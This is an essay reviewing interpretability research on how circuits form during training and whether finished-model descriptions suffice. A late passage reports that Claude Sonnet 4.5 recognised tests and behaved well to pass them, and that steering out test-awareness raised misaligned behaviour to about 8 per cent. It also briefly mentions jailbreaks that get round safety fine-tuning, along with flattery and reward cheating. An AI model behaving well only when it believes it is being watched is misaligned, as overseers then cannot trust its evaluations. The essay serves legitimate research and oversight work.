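The universality hypothesis is that networks trained on related tasks arrive at similar internal solutions whatever their architecture or starting weights. Simon and colleagues cite regularities that recur across different systems as one reason to expect a scientific theory of deep learning, and think these regularities help identify what needs explaining. That seems right, because finding the same feature in many networks is evidence that training reaches it from many starting points, but doesn't supply a criterion under which the feature is optimal. The networks might also share the feature because their designers used similar optimisers and starting weights.

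The hypothesis has had mixed results even on tasks closely related to modular addition. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the rotation idea to other operations, including combining permutations (reorderings of a list). According to McCracken and colleagues, a later team examined networks trained on permutations under identical conditions and found a different, coset-based algorithm. Morwani and colleagues had meanwhile proved that weights of the kind the first team reported maximise the margin for permutation groups on up to five items, under assumptions like those for addition. Their theorem concerns the form of the weights, so both teams could accept it and still disagree about what the weights compute. An equilibrium explanation can be no better than the description of the circuit it explains, so researchers still need to work out how the finished circuit operates.

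There is some evidence of recurrence in large models. *Alternating Gradient Flows* cites studies that found Fourier features in pretrained language models doing arithmetic. These models learned from text, not addition tables, so the margin theorem doesn't cover them, and the resemblance could come from the data. Karkada and colleagues (2026) offer such an explanation, deriving the geometry of features from the statistics of the training data.

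The months of the year illustrate how such a derivation can work. Suppose how often two months occur together in text depends only on how far apart they are in the calendar. Each month then has the same pattern of co-occurrence as January, shifted round the year. The mathematics is the same as for modular addition with p = 12, and the patterns break down into waves. If the slowest wave is the strongest, a model that must compress these statistics into a few numbers per month will keep that wave first, which places the months on a circle in calendar order.

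This explains the circle without reference to the order of events in training, provided that training compresses the statistics in roughly this way. It doesn't explain which directions in the model's activations the circle occupies, because the random starting weights determine those. It also doesn't imply that the model has a circuit for adding months, since the circle would form even if no later layer used it to work out what comes three months after November.

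## Can a circuit in a language model be traced to its training?

Most of what researchers know about how circuits form comes from networks that classify handwritten characters or add numbers. A language model is harder to study because it learns many things at once, from text that nobody arranged for an experiment. Researchers seldom know its best solution in advance, and they can't easily clamp half of a circuit to ideal values, as they can in small models. Instead, they have compared checkpoints, changed how models train, and tried to trace individual attention heads to particular training texts. Comparing checkpoints is the easiest method, but it gives the weakest evidence about causes.

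### Following features across checkpoints

Researchers who train a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint get a separate dictionary of features for each one and have to guess which entries correspond. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for all the checkpoints. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on a middle layer of Pythia-160M and of Pythia-6.9B, using 32 checkpoints of each model from step 0 to step 143,000.

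For each token x, the crosscoder combines the activations from all 32 checkpoints into a single list of feature strengths fᵢ(x), most of which are zero. It then rebuilds the activations of each checkpoint t from that list:

âₜ(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢₜ + bₜ

Here dᵢₜ is the vector that represents feature i at checkpoint t, and bₜ is a constant. The crosscoder is trained with a penalty on the length of these vectors, so dᵢₜ shrinks towards zero at any checkpoint where feature i doesn't help to rebuild the activations. Ge and colleagues therefore use the length of dᵢₜ to measure how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint.

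Most features followed one of two patterns. Some were already present in the random starting weights, as Heap and colleagues' work suggests. These dropped suddenly around step 128, recovered, and then slowly faded. The others began to form mainly around step 1,000, some abruptly and some gradually, and most of them lasted for over 60 per cent of the checkpoints. Features also changed direction around step 1,000, ending up nearly at right angles to their earlier directions. Later features tended only weakly to be more complex. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 features from 1 to 5, the ratings correlated at 0.31 with the time at which each feature peaked, so timing accounts for only about a tenth of the variation.

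*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applies the same method to pairs and triplets of checkpoints. Between 1 billion and 286 billion tokens of Pythia's training, low-level and uninterpretable features faded, while detectors for grammatical categories appeared and grew stronger. These changes continued after the model's accuracy levelled off. As with the attention heads that Tigges and colleagues followed, the parts of a model that produce a behaviour can keep changing after the behaviour has stabilised.

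A crosscoder's record of features rising and falling doesn't show whether later features developed out of earlier ones, because the strength fᵢ(x) is the same for every checkpoint and only the direction can change. Suppose a feature first responds to the word "decision" and gradually comes to respond to every noun formed from a verb. A crosscoder would have to represent this as one feature fading and another growing, just as it would if an unrelated feature had replaced the first.

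### Why the order of appearance is not enough

Ge and colleagues also searched Pythia-6.9B for features connected with induction. Features that respond to the previous token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000, and induction features mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. They consider this order consistent with the fact that induction heads depend on previous-token heads.

It is consistent, but the delay is suspiciously long. Each step of Pythia's training covers about 2.1 million tokens, so step 10,000 comes after about 21 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Unless Pythia-6.9B is very unusual, its induction heads were working long before most of these features appeared, so the lack of a previous-token head can't have delayed them.

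Even if two structures always formed in the same order, that wouldn't show that one depends on the other. If two separate copies of the two-weight network are trained and the second starts with smaller weights, the first will finish first every time, but the second would take just as long without it. In a language model, some structures may regularly come first because the patterns they capture are more common in text or need fewer parts. Simultaneous growth doesn't show independence either, since two weights that depend on each other completely can grow at exactly the same time.

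Ge and colleagues go beyond timing in one respect. For a measure m of performance on some task, they estimate each feature's contribution as

contribution of feature i = fᵢ(x) × ∂m/∂fᵢ

This approximates how m would change if the feature were removed at that checkpoint. It can therefore link a rise in, say, subject-verb agreement to the features that produce it. These links are fairly described as causal, but they run from the feature to the model's output and don't show what caused the feature to form.

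The same caution applies to two findings that Biderman and colleagues summarise. The first is that language models form a "bigram subnetwork" early in training, which is a part of the model that predicts the next token from the current one alone. A bigram is a pair of neighbouring tokens. Chang and Bergen (2025) provided evidence for this subnetwork from inside the models. The models' predictions are consistent with this, since they resemble the frequencies of single tokens at first, then those of pairs, then those of triplets, in models of different sizes and designs.

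It makes sense for bigrams to come early, because predicting from the current token doesn't require attention heads to move information from other positions. But later circuits could build on the bigram subnetwork or have to displace it, or it could just be the first to finish forming. The order of appearance would be the same in all three cases, so researchers would have to prevent or delay the bigram subnetwork and see what happened to the rest.

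Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) divided the loss by type of example and found sudden improvements in particular skills that were not visible in the average loss curve. If a skill matters for one token in 1,000 and the loss on those tokens drops suddenly from 5 to 1, the average loss falls by only 0.004. The average will decline smoothly if hundreds of skills improve like this at different times. A smooth curve is therefore not evidence that circuits form gradually. Researchers can split the loss to choose which checkpoints to examine, although the sudden improvements they find will depend on how they divide the examples.

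### Suppressing syntactic attention

Researchers have to change training to learn whether one structure depends on another. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) did this in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* with BERT, a masked language model that they trained from scratch on books and Wikipedia. BERT fills in hidden tokens (15 per cent of the text here) using the words on both sides, rather than predicting the next token.

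Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. In "builds ugly nests", one head may connect "nests" with its adjective, "ugly", and another with its verb, "builds". Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure. To measure it, they took the best head for each kind of relation and counted how often the word it attended to most was the correct one. They measured grammatical ability separately, using pairs of sentences in which only one is acceptable English. The model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher score, so guessing would get 50 per cent of pairs right.

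In all three of their ordinary runs, the loss fell steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000. Syntactic attention shot up as the fall began, and grammatical accuracy jumped soon afterwards, while the loss was still falling. This is a regular order of the kind that proves little. There was even some evidence against a connection, because runs with more syntactic attention were not better at grammar than runs with less. So Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

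loss = ordinary loss + λ Σ γ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The sum covers every pair of grammatically related words. For each pair, γ is the strongest attention from the first word to the second in any head, plus the strongest in the other direction. A positive λ suppresses syntactic attention and a negative λ promotes it. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were:

| Syntactic attention | Loss | Grammatical pairs right | Average score on other language tasks after fine-tuning |
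|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 0.59 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 0.69 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 0.74 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical ability, but their results support only a weaker claim. A model trained with the penalty throughout still got 67 per cent of the pairs right, and they acknowledge that it eventually came to represent some of the grammar in other ways. Suppressing syntactic attention did remove the sudden jump in accuracy, which is good evidence that the jump depends on it. Promoting syntactic attention didn't improve grammar, and it made the model much worse at everything else.

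It's also unclear what permanently suppressing syntactic attention interferes with. The penalty still applied during testing, so the lower score could mean that a model needs syntactic attention to learn grammar, or only that it needs it to apply what it has learned. A word's grammatical neighbours are also often the words next to it, which are useful for many other reasons. Penalising attention to "ugly" when the model fills in "nests" removes information about meaning as well as syntax.

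Temporary suppression is more informative about training history because the penalty is removed before the test. Chen and colleagues removed the penalty at different steps and let training continue normally. When they removed it early, syntactic attention appeared sooner and rose higher than usual. Removing it at step 3,000 gave the lowest loss, but the difference was small and was not significant in longer runs.

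As Chen and colleagues left the penalty on for longer, the spike in syntactic attention became smaller and later, until it no longer happened. The turning point seems to be around step 6,000, when the loss of the suppressed models fell abruptly as they learned another way to predict the hidden words. Chen and colleagues suggest that suppression leads a model to use all the words in a passage, regardless of how near they are. When the penalty was lifted after this change, the usual spike never appeared. The models that did worst on every measure were those for which it was lifted during the change.

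After the penalty ended, all these models had the same architecture, objective and source of data, but whether they developed syntactic attention depended on what had happened in the first few thousand steps. That counts against an equilibrium explanation of this structure, at least for runs of this length. The result was the same 50,000 steps after the penalty ended in each run, but models without syntactic attention might still develop it with much longer training. The timing may also differ under other training schedules, since the learning rate was still rising from zero during the first 10,000 steps.

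The experiment shows what follows from having syntactic attention and that early training can prevent it, but not why BERT ordinarily develops it. Chen and colleagues attribute its early appearance to simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple patterns first. This seems plausible, but they didn't vary that bias.

### From an attention head back to its training examples

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) start with an induction head or a previous-token head and look for the training examples that helped to form it. Their method adapts influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one training example had been given slightly more weight.

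The derivation is short. At the weights θ that minimise the average loss, the gradient of that loss is zero. Now give one example z a small extra weight ε. The minimum moves by some amount Δθ, and the gradient at the new minimum must again be zero, so to a first approximation

H Δθ + ε ∇L(z) = 0

where L(z) is the loss on the example and H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the average loss curves around its minimum. Solving for Δθ and multiplying by the gradient of whatever quantity f one is interested in gives

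influence of z on f = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A positive value means that more weight on z would increase f.

For example, suppose a model has one parameter, θ, trained to be close to the numbers 1, 2 and 6, with a loss of ½(θ − z)² for each number z. The best value is their average, 3. Here H is 1, so if f is θ, the influence of each example is z − θ. This is +3 for the 6 and −2 for the 1, so giving the 6 more weight raises θ and giving the 1 more weight lowers it. Removing the 6 means setting ε to −1/3, and the formula predicts that θ will fall to 2. It actually falls to 1.5, because the formula is accurate only for small changes in ε.

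In most earlier work, f was the model's loss on a test example. Chen, Luo and Pan replace it with a measure of what a particular head does, and calculate the gradients and the Hessian only for that head's weights. For an induction head, they measure how much its output raises the score of the right token in a version of the repetition test. For a previous-token head, they measure its average attention to the previous token. So they can use this method only when someone has already described what the head does.

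The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss rises in every direction from it. The second assumption fails even for the two-weight network, because moving along the curve ab = 1 doesn't change the loss, so H has no inverse. The first assumption also fails for a language model in the middle of training. Chen, Luo and Pan have to approximate H, because the exact calculation would be far too large. The scores are therefore best treated as guesses about which examples matter. Chen, Luo and Pan say that influence scores don't establish causation, and they tested the scores by retraining.

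### Removing and repeating the examples

Chen, Luo and Pan ran the retraining experiments on Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million weights. They scored every training example from the period when the head was forming. For the induction head in the smallest model, they scored 1,024,000 examples from steps 1,000 to 1,999 and selected the 100,000 with the highest scores. Then they trained the model again, either ignoring the gradients from those examples or inserting extra copies of them.

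The highest-scoring examples were full of repetition, often over long distances. They included XML files that repeat the same tags around successive blocks of encoded data, program code, mathematical text in LaTeX, database rows, and strings of meaningless characters repeated many times. The top 10 per cent of examples contributed up to half of the total positive influence.

Removing the selected examples delayed or weakened the head, and repeating them made it form sooner. Removing or repeating the same number of random examples had little effect. Chen, Luo and Pan also built a stricter comparison set, matched to the selected examples on repeated token pairs and triplets, subject area and predictability. This set had less effect, so the method finds something more than short repeated phrases, though it isn't clear what.

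This is the most direct evidence so far that particular text in a natural training set affects an identified part of a language model. But the heads formed with or without the selected examples, and the models eventually reached similar scores. Induction behaviour also developed when Chen, Luo and Pan ignored a random 95 per cent of the examples in the critical period. The XML files affected when the head formed, but its existence seems to depend on repetition throughout the data. A list of top-ranked files would therefore be a misleading explanation of why the model has an induction head.

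Their results also help explain why the heads appear suddenly. Influential examples were spread evenly over the training period, with no burst of repetitive text just before the heads appeared. When Chen, Luo and Pan replaced the influential examples from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential ones from earlier or later steps, the replacements also worked. A steady supply of similar data evidently produced an abrupt change, a process they describe as steady accumulation up to a threshold. The two-weight network's loss likewise falls abruptly although its task never changes.

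Examples selected for one induction head affected other induction heads about ten times as much as they affected other kinds of heads. The data therefore seem to promote induction in general rather than in a particular head. In the 160-million-weight model, some heads became much weaker after an intervention while others became stronger, as if the weaker heads' function had moved to the stronger ones. Explaining why head 10 of layer 5 does induction and its neighbour doesn't would probably require looking at the starting weights.

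More seriously, the method counts only an example's direct effect on the head's own weights. Text that mainly strengthens a previous-token head will help an induction head form, but the method leaves out this indirect effect. Chen, Luo and Pan acknowledge this and leave it to future work. The missing effects could be large, because in the small networks that Singh and colleagues studied, most of the delay came from waiting for the other parts.

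Chen, Luo and Pan also tried to reproduce the effect with artificial text. They gave the top 2,000 examples from the smallest model to a language model, DeepSeek-V3, which extracted about 900 patterns and wrote programs to generate new text that followed them. Adding this text raised the induction scores of all four models, measured at the end of the period studied, by 10 to 16 per cent. The new text shared the structure of the original examples but not their subject matter, so the structure probably produces the effect. Oddly, patterns taken from the 160-million-weight model raised that model's own score by less than 3 per cent, while patterns from the smallest model raised it by 10 per cent. They see this as a sign that the same patterns work at every scale, but it could also mean that DeepSeek-V3 extracts patterns unreliably.

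They also make a stronger claim, that induction heads produce in-context learning. In-context learning improved when they added influential examples and got worse when they removed them, which they take as direct causal evidence. But the intervention changed the data, and repetitive text might improve both induction heads and other ways of using the context. They concede that such hidden factors are possible. A cleaner test would change the head and leave the data alone, as Olsson and colleagues did when they altered how keys are computed.

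### What is held fixed?

Biderman and colleagues point out that asking how much one XML file contributed to a model's induction head can mean two different things. One could shuffle the training data, train the model many times with and without the file, and compare the averages. Or one could ask how this particular training run would have turned out without the file, with the rest of the data in the same order. The answers differ because data used late in training tends to affect the model more. According to Biderman and colleagues, researchers often confuse the two questions.

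The effect of a training example can depend on when it appears in training. In a toy model with one weight that starts at 0, let each example move the weight halfway towards the example's value. The examples are 8, 0 and 0. If the 8 comes first, the weight goes to 4, then 2, then 1. If the 8 comes second, the weight ends at 2, and if it comes last, at 4. Without the 8, the weight stays at 0. The 8 therefore adds 1 to the final weight in a run where it comes first, but about 2.3 on average across the three positions. An influence function measures something different from both, because it describes a model at its optimum, where the order of the data makes no difference.

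To explain why a particular model has a particular head, one should hold the training run fixed, but to explain why models trained on the same text tend to have induction heads, one should ask about reshuffled data, since the order in any one run is then an accident. Chen, Luo and Pan kept the original order and random seed when they retrained, so their removal experiments address why the particular model has the head. The two explanations may be similar for induction heads, because influential examples are plentiful and evenly spread, but they could differ greatly for a structure that depends on a few rare documents.

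Even when the run is fixed, if 100,000 examples all push a head in the same direction, removing any one of them will change almost nothing, but removing all of them will noticeably delay the head's development. The first result therefore doesn't show that none of the examples mattered. Researchers meet the same problem when they ablate one of several redundant heads.

### Cost and access

Tracing a head to its training data is not very expensive. Chen, Luo and Pan report the time it took on A100 graphics processors:

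| Model | Weights | Processor-hours for tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 14 million | 11.6 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 47.3 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 1 billion | 80 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 7 billion | 384 |

The largest model has about 500 times as many weights as the smallest, but the calculation took only about 33 times as many hours, partly because it covers only one head's weights. These times are for only part of training.

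Checking the result requires retraining, which takes too much compute for larger models. Chen, Luo and Pan retrained no model with more than 160 million weights. For the two OLMo models, they could only inspect the examples that the method ranked highest. The repetition in these examples was looser than in those for the smallest Pythia, and included alphabetical word lists, tables of monthly figures and lists of similar search phrases. This is suggestive, but nobody removed those examples to see whether the heads formed later. The largest model with causal evidence is therefore about one-fortieth the size of the largest one they traced.

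Small models may not be reliable substitutes for large ones. When Biderman and colleagues tried to predict which passages a large model would memorise, its own early checkpoints gave better predictions than smaller, fully trained models. If the same is true of circuits, researchers will need checkpoints from the model they want to explain.

Repeating the work on Pythia also requires the training data in their original order, the optimiser settings and the random seed. EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, published all of this along with the checkpoints. But the heads formed so quickly that Chen, Luo and Pan had to train the models again themselves and save checkpoints more often.

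Outside researchers can't trace a circuit to its training in a commercial model whose developer keeps the data and checkpoints private. The developer could, because it has the data and can save checkpoints as often as storage allows, and tracing a few heads would take little compute compared with the original training run. Retraining a frontier model to test the result would take too much compute even for its developer, but it could run a smaller test by going back to a checkpoint from just before a structure formed, training briefly with and without the suspected data, and comparing the two results. Chen, Luo and Pan started some of their interventions from saved checkpoints in this way. For a head that takes 1,000 steps to form, the two runs would total about 2,000 steps, under 2 per cent of a training run as long as Pythia's.

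## Is a mechanistic description enough?

Tracing how a circuit arose during training takes checkpoints, training data and often new training runs, and few researchers have access to these for a large model. They don't need them if a description of the finished network is enough. People have argued that it is enough for three purposes: predicting what a network will do, answering the questions interpretability researchers set out to answer, and keeping AI systems under control.

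### The weights screen off the history

A network's output depends on its weights, its input and any random choice the software makes when it picks a token. How the weights got their values makes no further difference. Statisticians say that A screens off B if, once we know A, learning B doesn't change our predictions. Here the weights screen off the training history. With y for the output, x for the input, θ for the weights and h for the history,

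P(y | x, θ, h) = P(y | x, θ)

This suggests an argument for sufficiency:

1. Given the weights and the input, the training history doesn't help to predict the output.
2. A mechanistic description contains everything in the weights that matters to the output.
3. Something that doesn't help to predict an output, given the description, isn't needed to explain that output.

Premise 1 is true. The two-weight networks that started at (2, 0) and (2.5, 1.5) ended with the same weights, so they will return the same output for every input until someone trains them again. Premise 3 is reasonable too, but it limits the conclusion to outputs and leaves open why the circuit exists.

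Premise 2 is the weak one. A circuit description is far shorter than the list of weights, and researchers check it on a sample of inputs. Networks with different weights can fit the same description and still differ on inputs that nobody tried. Biderman and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which neurons and directions in BERT seemed to stand for simple concepts, partly because the researchers' datasets covered only a narrow range of text. If D is the description, then P(y | x, D, h) may differ from P(y | x, D), and in that case the history h helps predict y.

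### Two rules for parentheses

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested how well a network's internals reveal what it will do with an unfamiliar kind of input. They trained 270 small transformers to judge whether a string of parentheses is valid. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing parentheses among the first j symbols of a string of length n. A counting rule accepts the string if

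o(n) = c(n)

and a nesting rule also requires

o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j

so that no parenthesis closes before it has opened. Every training string satisfied both rules, like "(())", or neither, like "((()". The 1,000 test strings, such as "())(", satisfied only the counting rule.

The models had one to three layers, two or four heads per layer, and one of three settings for weight decay, including none. Li and colleagues trained each combination 15 times, varying the starting weights and the order of the data. Every model classified at least 99 per cent of ordinary strings correctly, but results on the test strings varied widely. Some models accepted all of them, as the counting rule requires, and a few rejected all of them. Changing only the starting weights or only the data order could shift the share of rejections by more than 90 percentage points.

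Most one-layer models counted, but 18 of them accepted a test string exactly when it began with an opening parenthesis. They can't have relied on this rule for ordinary strings, because it accepts half of the invalid ones. All 18 were among the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay.

Suppose someone tests a description of a one-layer model only on ordinary strings and concludes that it counts. The same description might fit all 90 one-layer models. Knowing how the model was trained would then change what one should expect of it:

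| What one knows about the one-layer model | Models that follow the first-symbol rule on test strings |
|---|---|
| It gets ordinary strings right | 18 of 90 (20%) |
| It also trained without weight decay | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| It also trained with weight decay | 0 of 60 |

Either the complete weights or the model's responses to a few test strings would settle the matter without any history. But someone has to think of running that test first, and the history gives them a reason to run it.

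Checkpoints also suggest where the rule came from. Many models that ended up counting had earlier rejected about 55 per cent of the test strings, as a model that follows the first-symbol rule would. Li and colleagues therefore suspect that weight decay normally removes a vestigial circuit, and that the 18 models kept it but learned to suppress it on ordinary strings, though not on strange ones. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers inferred the circuit from behaviour and could check judgements on individual strings at only five checkpoints.

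### Attention patterns that predict but don't cause

Li and colleagues next tried to predict the deeper models' behaviour from their attention to ordinary strings. In "())(", the running difference o(j) − c(j) is 1, 0, −1, 0, so the third position violates the nesting rule. A head tracks violations in a string if some threshold separates its attention to violating positions from its attention to the others, whichever gets more. Li and colleagues called a head hierarchical if it tracked violations in at least 80 per cent of the ordinary strings that contained both kinds of position.

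The researchers expected a model with a hierarchical head to follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with such a head rejected more than half of the test strings. Of all the models that did so, 68 per cent had such a head. Nesting was common, which makes the 96 per cent less impressive. Only 2 per cent of two-layer models rejected fewer than a fifth of the test strings, so guessing "nesting" every time would probably have worked well for them. Still, the association held at each depth separately, and attention patterns improved on predictions from the training settings alone.

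Li and colleagues examined 79 models that turn statements into questions, looking for attention heads that attend to the main auxiliary verb. Of the models with such a head, 76 per cent usually applied the correct rule to unfamiliar sentences. The head was present in 85 per cent of all the models that usually applied the rule correctly.

To test whether the patterns cause the behaviour, Li and colleagues made every head in the parenthesis models attend equally to all earlier tokens. Accuracy on ordinary strings fell by only 0.6 per cent on average. On the test strings, models with heads that consistently attended to violations got worse, but models with another kind of hierarchical head, whose attention pattern depended on whether the final position was itself a violation, got better. The presence of this second kind of head therefore indicated that a model followed the nesting rule, even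 though the head made the model follow it less well. In the question-forming models, ablating the predictive heads left behaviour essentially unchanged.

Across models, the effect of ablating attention correlated at only 0.24 between ordinary strings and test strings. Someone who used only ordinary strings would have concluded that attention hardly mattered, which was false for the test strings. This is a serious problem for premise 2, since researchers usually check circuits on familiar inputs.

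One doesn't necessarily need a model's training history. Li and colleagues made their predictions from finished models, without consulting checkpoints. But they knew which attention patterns were associated with nesting only because they had hundreds of models to compare, and nobody has hundreds of versions of a frontier model. They acknowledge that the approach may be hard to transfer to larger models.

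Causal descriptions can also be good for predicting how a network will behave on new inputs. Li and colleagues mention Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who inspected a language model's attention patterns, proposed a specific way it could fail, and confirmed this by constructing a kind of visual illusion for it. A description that passes such a test deserves more confidence than one that only fits the examples used to find it.

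### How a network works, and nothing more

A circuit description may serve its author's purpose even if it is an incomplete guide to behaviour. One should judge a description by the question its author asked, and most people who describe circuits ask how a network works. On this view, a circuit description can leave out the circuit's origin, just as a factory's wiring diagram can leave out the factory's history.

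This seems right, so the complaint applies only to papers that go beyond describing a circuit and say why it is there.

Nobody seems to have counted how many papers on neural network circuits need to explain how those circuits arose. If most work in the field is descriptive, as Biderman and colleagues say, most papers probably don't need to, and Biderman and colleagues' criticism becomes a disagreement about which questions deserve more attention. They think explaining why a model gave a certain output is useful to companies, but they consider it more scientific to ask why the model developed that behaviour.

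Some papers do make claims about how circuits arose, with varying support. Zhong and colleagues only conjectured that the pizza network's companion circles formed early. In contrast, Nanda and colleagues supported their claims about grokking with measurements made during training, as did Ranadive and colleagues for class-selective neurons. The division of labour between describing circuits and explaining their origin does not exempt any of these claims from needing its own evidence.

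A less obvious extension is to describe a circuit in one model and then write about how "language models" perform the task, which implies that training tends to produce the circuit. Biderman and colleagues point out that when researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 Small, they typically don't know whether it exists in GPT-2 Medium, in a model trained with another random seed, or earlier in training. One model isn't enough to support the general claim, but researchers could support it by comparing finished models from several runs, without following any run from start to finish.

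### Understanding enough to act

Another argument that a mechanistic description is enough is that people want interpretability so they can monitor or edit models. For that, they need to know which internal states produce a behaviour now, but not how those states arose, just as a doctor can lower a fever without knowing where the patient caught the infection.

The pragmatic camp in interpretability holds a similar view. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team found progress disappointing and now prefers problems that bear directly on the safety of future AI. It measures progress by "proxy tasks", such as discovering a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model. In the podcast host Robert Wiblin's blunter summary, Neel Nanda, a member of the team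 and a founding figure in the field, thinks the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability is "probably dead".

The team's main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped unexpectedly to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Researchers then used a steering vector, a fixed direction added to or subtracted from a model's activations. When they subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests, the rate rose to roughly 8 per cent. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts and did at least as well as the sparse autoencoders that the field had worked on for years. The team concludes that "Partial understanding sufficed".

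In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao defends the other camp, whose aim he describes as "to fully understand how neural networks work". He argues that mechanistic understanding makes it much easier to find out what is going on, and he sees progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits. According to Barez and colleagues, supporters of this ambitious camp doubt that partial understanding can rule out hidden failures or deception. They want circuits shown to be necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, though Gao concedes that current tools fall far short of that.

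The two camps disagree about how completely researchers must understand a finished model, so explaining how its circuits arose doesn't belong to either side. Barez and colleagues note that research on training can be pragmatic, such as building a simple probe that gives early warning during a training run, or ambitious, such as developing a theory of why a circuit forms.

Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows that one can sometimes fix a practical problem without knowing its origin. Christopher Potts gives two engineering examples in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a method for interpreting image classifiers to find a better one. More recently, the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers. In the second case, researchers used a description of a mechanism in finished networks to design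 new ones, which suggests that descriptions are useful for more than repairs. A designer who knows what induction heads do can work out which operation a new architecture should support, even if nobody knows how the heads form.

The first of the argument's two weaknesses is that an edit acts on inputs its designers haven't seen, and the parentheses models show how badly results on familiar inputs can mislead. Google DeepMind's team recognises a version of this problem, saying that a core difficulty in suppressing awareness of tests is checking that the behaviour came from that awareness and isn't a side effect of the intervention.

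The other weakness is that changing the training may work better. Barez and colleagues cite studies in which developers removed hazardous information from the training data, and the resulting models needed substantially more fine-tuning to acquire it. To choose that remedy, developers need some knowledge of how the data affect what a model learns, which a description of the finished model doesn't supply.

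### Prediction, intervention and design

Biderman and colleagues make the fullest case for studying training. They borrow the film-making phrase "fix it in post", which means leaving mistakes to be corrected after shooting. When the image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This made the pictures more varied but left the model as biased as before. Safety fine-tuning can be similarly shallow, and users have got round it by putting a request in the past tense or in a language with little training data.

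They propose three abilities as signs that a science of AI is making progress:

- Prediction means forecasting a property of a model from its training setup, preferably before training begins.
- Intervention means noticing during training that a model is developing badly and correcting its course.
- Design means choosing the desired properties in advance and constructing a training procedure that reliably produces them.

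Their example of a successful prediction is Darwin's moth. In 1862 Darwin examined an orchid with a nectar spur almost 30 centimetres long and inferred that Madagascar must have a moth with a tongue long enough to reach the nectar. Naturalists found it more than four decades later. In AI, developers can already forecast a model's loss from its size and the amount of computation used to train it. Forecasting which passages a model will memorise is harder. One team predicted that models would memorise text more often if they saw it later in training. The team found no such effect, but later studies with better methods confirmed the prediction.

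Designing a model's behavior is harder still. Suppose a developer wants an image generator to show women in each profession at their real-world rate. Matching the training images to those rates doesn't achieve this, and Biderman and colleagues know of no training method that does. Describing the circuits of a finished generator might show how it associates professions with gender, but not what proportion of women to include in the training images.

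Biderman and colleagues say that these abilities are necessary but not sufficient signs of understanding. Someone could predict a property by fitting a curve to past training runs, or find a good procedure by trying thousands, without understanding either. The researchers want a theory that explains why training produces the behaviour it does.

Their proposal favors one side, however, because all three abilities concern training. One could also test, for example, whether a description of a finished network predicts its response to an unfamiliar input or to an ablation, and good circuit descriptions pass some tests of this kind. A description that fails to predict training is incomplete as a science of AI, but it may still explain what the network does.

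A better argument for their view is that an account of a training process can apply to every model the process produces, while a circuit description applies at first to one set of weights. This matters when developers replace their models every few months, because they would otherwise have to start the analysis again for each one.

Biderman and colleagues also answer four views that conflict with their own:

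| View | Claim | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering sufficiency | Large experiments, benchmarks and later fixes are enough while systems keep improving | These methods work, but success at one scale gives limited guidance at the next |
| Scepticism about theory | Networks are too complex, or training too random, for a useful theory | Partial theories already predict some things, and statistical theories of random processes succeed in other sciences |
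| Automated research | AI systems can do the research, whether or not people understand the results | If the research is itself a black box, people gain better models but no understanding or control |
| Safety pragmatism | Deployment is too urgent to wait for deeper theory | Short-term safeguards are often necessary, and a science of training would supplement them |

The replies to engineering sufficiency and safety pragmatism matter most here because both views rest on the same idea as practical sufficiency. Biderman and colleagues concede a good deal to both. They claim only that fixing finished models leaves developers unable to anticipate the next failure, not that it is useless. They go further in calling many recurring safety failures, including jailbreaks, a direct result of the "fix it in post" attitude. Establishing that would require showing that models trained with a better understanding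 don't fail in the same ways. The filtered-data experiments are a start, but they cover hazardous knowledge, not jailbreaks in general.

Barez and colleagues, whose paper shares several coauthors with this one, clarify that fine-tuning after pretraining is also training, and that flattery of users and cheating on rewards arise mainly at that stage. The criticism is aimed at developers who use fine-tuning to suppress a behaviour without asking why it developed, not at fine-tuning itself.

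### A physics to go with the biology

Simon and colleagues expect the missing theory to resemble physics. They call it "learning mechanics", because gradients move a network through the space of possible weights during training much as forces move an object through physical space. The network settles near a minimum of the loss, as a physical system settles near a minimum of energy. They think learning mechanics should relate to mechanistic interpretability as physics relates to biology.

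They propose that this physics could help the biology in two ways. It could explain how mechanisms form during training, and it could test assumptions that interpretability researchers rely on, such as that features correspond to directions in a network's activations or that a circuit can be located in a small part of the network. With a mathematical account of learning, researchers might be able to tell when such assumptions hold and when they fail. These assumptions affect the quality of the description itself. If training under certain conditions spreads a computation thinly over the whole network, a researcher who looks for a small circuit there will produce a misleading description.

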